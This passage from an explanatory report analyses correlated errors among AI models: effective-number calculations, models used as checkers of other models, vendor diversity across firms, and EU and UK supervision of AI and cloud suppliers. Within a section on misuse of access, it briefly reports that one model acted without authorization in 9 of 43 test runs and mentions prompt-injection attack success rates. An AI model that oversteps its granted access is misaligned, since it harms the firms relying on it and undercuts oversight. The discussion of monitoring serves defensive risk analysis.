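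On Helm, a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A common origin seems the most likely explanation. If that is right, a customer who bought both for variety would in effect have two copies of the same model.

The study also supports Nadella's rule that a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. When the researchers graded other models using one model's answers as the key, the scores of less accurate models were too high because shared mistakes were marked correct. Models from the same provider often gained the most. Using a checker from another developer reduces this problem, but the checker still misses mistakes it would have made itself.

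Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used identical rankings, 75% would have got none. Some agreement is desirable in hiring, since a poor applicant should do badly at most firms, but the result shows that a market with many models can be much less varied than the number of models suggests.

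### The effective number of models

There is a simple way to express how much variety a group of models provides. Suppose *N* models each estimate something, their errors all have the same variance, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *r*. Averaging the estimates cancels some of the error. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/*N* of a single model's. If they are correlated, it is [1 + (*N* − 1) *r*]/*N* of a single model's. The effective number of models is the number of independent ones that would do equally well:

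*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*).

The expression 1 + (*N* − 1) *r* also appeared in the variance of yearly failures across firms, where it measured how much correlation increases the swings in the total. Here it measures how much correlation reduces the benefit of averaging.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues applied the formula to small open-weight models that had to pick the true answer from two options, on questions designed around common misconceptions. In four model families, the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent models. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40.

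The last row of this table uses a correlation from a separate study, of three well-known commercial models.

| Group | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 2 models from different families | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| 10 models from different families | 0.40 | 2.17 |
| 3 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 0.77 | 1.18 |

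Adding more models can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*, which is about 1.5 for copies of the same model, where *r* is 0.68. Two models from different families are worth slightly more than ten copies of one. Begin and colleagues saw this limit in practice when they let copies of a Llama model bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and increasing the market to 40 copies didn't improve its accuracy.

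Part of the similarity between copies seems to come from preference training, the stage that makes a model a useful assistant. In one model family whose developer published versions from before and after this stage, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. If commercial developers' preference training has the same effect, it makes copies of their models fail together more often.

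Giving copies of one model different roles was easier than adding a second model family and worked almost as well. When the researchers assigned ten copies roles such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. This agrees with the scaffold experiments, where instructions could change behaviour considerably, but the result comes from a short workshop paper that tested small models on true-or-false knowledge.

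The figure for commercial models comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events with known outcomes that people had forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. The correlations stayed about the same when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". For comparison, he cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

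That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50% to every question would make identical errors, giving a correlation of 1, even though they share no bias and neither copied the other. Because the outcome is part of every error, any two forecasters who are often unsure will appear closely correlated. The human figures only partly fix this problem, because they come from other research and may not use the same kinds of questions. All three models are also old by now.

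### The baseline objection

The problem with Spiro's measure is an example of a more general one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models can agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, which the researcher has to choose. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model is right 70% of the time overall. A baseline that uses only this overall accuracy predicts that the models will be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. The actual figure is 82% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or 66% overall. The correlation between their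 results is 0.19, all of which comes from the mix of easy and hard questions.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

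Researchers who allow for difficulty have to infer which questions are hard from the models' answers, so if all the models are alike, their shared blind spots look like hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the measured correlation among them fell to the level of noise. It returned as they added models from other developers. They can't tell whether the Helm models fail independently or are so alike that the method can't detect their correlation.

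A second model used as a checker will miss many of the first one's mistakes, whether models fail together because they resemble one another or because some tasks are hard for every model. The cause matters more when deciding what to fix. More variety among developers might reduce failures caused by similar training, whereas hard tasks need a different kind of check, such as a program that compares dates or a person with time to review the work.

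### Wrong answers and misuse of access

These studies measured correlated wrong answers, which are different from correlated misuse of access. The models only answered questions and had no access to misuse, and choosing the wrong answer about chemistry is not an unauthorized action. The tests allowed only a few possible mistakes, so models could easily make the same one, while an agent with broad tools can go wrong in many more ways. Wrong answers were also common, and rare, serious errors may not be correlated to the same degree.

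The limited evidence on misuse suggests that models differ more in this respect. In the British tests, Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 runs, while five other models did so in none of their 44 runs combined. If those five had shared Mythos 5's rate, the chance of no such run would have been about one in 30,000, but this overstates the certainty because some of the Mythos runs influenced one another. Injected text that worked on weak models also rarely worked on strong ones. But Irregular's tests, in which models from three developers entered real companies' systems, show that changing vendors doesn't guarantee protection. The figures of 0.40, 0.68 and 0.77 therefore shouldn't be used to calculate how many firms would suffer a break-in together. They are more relevant to the narrower question of how well one model checks another's decisions.

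Suppose the acting model and the checker each misjudge 1% of requested changes, and a wrong change goes through only if both misjudge it. The probability that both misjudge a change is *p*² + *r p* (1 − *p*), where *p* is 0.01 and *r* is the correlation between their errors.

| Checker | Correlation | Wrong changes that go through |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| Copy of the acting model | 0.68 | 0.68% |
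| Model from another family | 0.40 | 0.41% |
| Fully independent check | 0 | 0.01% |

An independent check reduces the error a hundredfold, while a model from another family reduces it by a factor of about two and a half. (In Huyut's simulated bank, review by a second copy also cut violations by about a third, though the close match is partly luck.) The correlations may be too high or too low for any real task, but even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a second check. This is a good reason to put an enforced limit on permissions first and treat the second model as an addition.

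### Variety within a firm and across an economy

A firm can fully follow Nadella's diversity principle without making the mix of models across the economy any more varied. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, models A and B come from different developers, and a flaw in A makes it request a harmful change.

| Arrangement | Firms with agents that request the harmful change | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
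| Every firm uses only A | 1,000 | All agents are affected |
| 500 firms use only A, and 500 use only B | 500 | All agents are affected |
| Every firm uses A for half its agents and B for the rest | 1,000 | Half the agents are affected |
| Every firm uses A to act and B to approve | 1,000 | Depends on whether B catches the change |

If every firm divides its agents between A and B, no firm depends on one supplier, but a flaw in either one reaches all the firms on the same day. If half the firms use only A and the other half use only B, a flaw affects the same number of agents in half as many firms. For a firm that can keep working with half its agents, a partial failure is better than a total one. But for an incident-response company, which has to send people to every victim, 1,000 partial failures may be worse than 500 total ones. Dividing the agents also doesn't protect a firm if an attacker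 needs only half of them to take over its accounts.

Approval by B is much stronger protection, but B is also the same everywhere. It will tend to judge the same harmful change alike at every firm, so if it has a 41% chance of missing the change, the number of firms harmed is likely to be close to 0 or close to 1,000, rather than around 410. Local differences in instructions would weaken this effect somewhat.

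To spread the risk across an economy, firms would have to make different choices from one another. But a firm usually can't find out what the others have chosen, even if it is willing to choose differently for everyone else's sake.

### What a second model costs

The second-best model may be considerably worse. In Anthropic's tests, contest attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, its closest rival. If a firm that used only Opus 5 moved half of its exposed work to Muse Spark, it would depend less on Anthropic, but the average attack success rate would rise from 2.0% to about 9.3%. These figures come from one developer and cover one kind of attack, but the same trade-off arises whenever models differ in quality.

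Adding a second model lowers the risk only if dangerous actions require both models. If both agents hold keys to the same systems and either can act alone, the second adds risk. With independent 1% chances of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99%. Requiring both models, however, means that both must be running. If each is independently available 99.5% of the time, the firm can't take these actions for about 87 hours a year, compared with about 44 when it needs only one model. An order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 would block these actions at every firm that relied on the withdrawn model to approve them.

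A firm that uses two models also has to pay for more computing, test every new version from both developers, adjust its instructions to each model, and send its data to another supplier. Many firms would connect the models through a routing library, which can become a shared cause of failure, as happened with LiteLLM. Large companies can do all this for a few critical processes. A small company is probably better off with a single good model, an access key with narrow permissions, and a person who approves dangerous changes.

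### What financial-stability bodies have said

Financial regulators have thought about shared suppliers for longer than most, because one bank's failure can bring down others. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, named dependence on a small number of AI suppliers as a vulnerability. It also listed the risk that institutions using similar models would trade in similar ways. Its October 2025 report on how authorities could monitor these risks found that they were still at an early stage of collecting data.

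The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in April 2025 that a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It compared this to the collective mispricing before the 2008 crisis. In a survey published by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that financial firms named, and three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers. Models were then somewhat less concentrated than cloud services, but the market changes quickly and these two-year-old figures may be out of date.

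Most of these warnings concern wrong estimates, similar trades and interrupted services, so the studies of correlated answers are directly relevant to them. Those studies are less informative about agents that can change a bank's accounts or permissions.

### How the EU and the UK supervise shared suppliers

Regulators traditionally supervised banks and left them to supervise their own suppliers. That works poorly when hundreds of banks use one cloud company, because no single bank can demand much of it, and none can see how many other banks would fail at the same time.

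The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. It requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services, and the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to identify critical suppliers. The authorities consider how many firms depend on a supplier, how important those firms are, whether the service supports critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it. Each critical supplier then has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer.

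In Britain, a 2023 act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury first consults the regulators, whose detailed rules took effect on January 1, 2025.

| | DORA (EU) | Critical third parties regime (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three EU financial authorities | The Treasury |
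| What supervisors can do | Demand information, inspect, issue recommendations | Make rules, demand information, investigate, give directions |
| If the supplier resists | Daily fines for refusing information or inspection; national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service | Public censure, or limits on serving financial firms |
| Designations | 19 companies in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |

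The EU's first list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle and SAP. Several of these companies develop models, and the three cloud businesses also sell access to other developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that American businesses pay most often, were not on the list. So supervisors could already ask Google or Microsoft about the systems that serve a model to banks, but they had no such authority over OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities revise the list every year, and it is unclear whether they had added a specialist model developer by December 2026.

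Britain had designated no companies under its regime a year after the rules took effect. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the delay and urged the government to designate the main AI and cloud providers. It is unclear whether the Treasury had designated a model developer by December.

DORA's definition of a digital service is broad enough to include a served model, so the authorities could probably designate Anthropic or OpenAI without a change in the law. Open-weight models fit less well, because a bank that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines has no continuing supplier to supervise, even if a hundred other banks have downloaded the same file.

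Supervisors could press a designated developer to release updates in stages, give notice before retiring a version, and rehearse a sudden withdrawal with its customers. If the developer changed its release process to satisfy bank supervisors, customers outside finance would often benefit too, because they use the same version. But supervisors are unlikely to find a harmful disposition that the developer's own tests missed, because both regimes focus on whether a service keeps running and stays secure. A model may give employees too much access while the service runs normally.

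The registers may be the more useful part. Unlike payment records such as Ramp's, they can show which firms depend on a model through an application or a cloud company. They don't normally record which version an agent runs or what its key permits, so a supervisor would have to ask for those details to estimate the five shares.

A supervisor can also compare firms' plans for losing a supplier. DORA requires firms to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. Suppose 200 banks use Claude for a critical process, and each names GPT as its replacement. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if Claude were withdrawn, all 200 banks would move to GPT in the same week, and only someone who had read all the plans could see this in advance.
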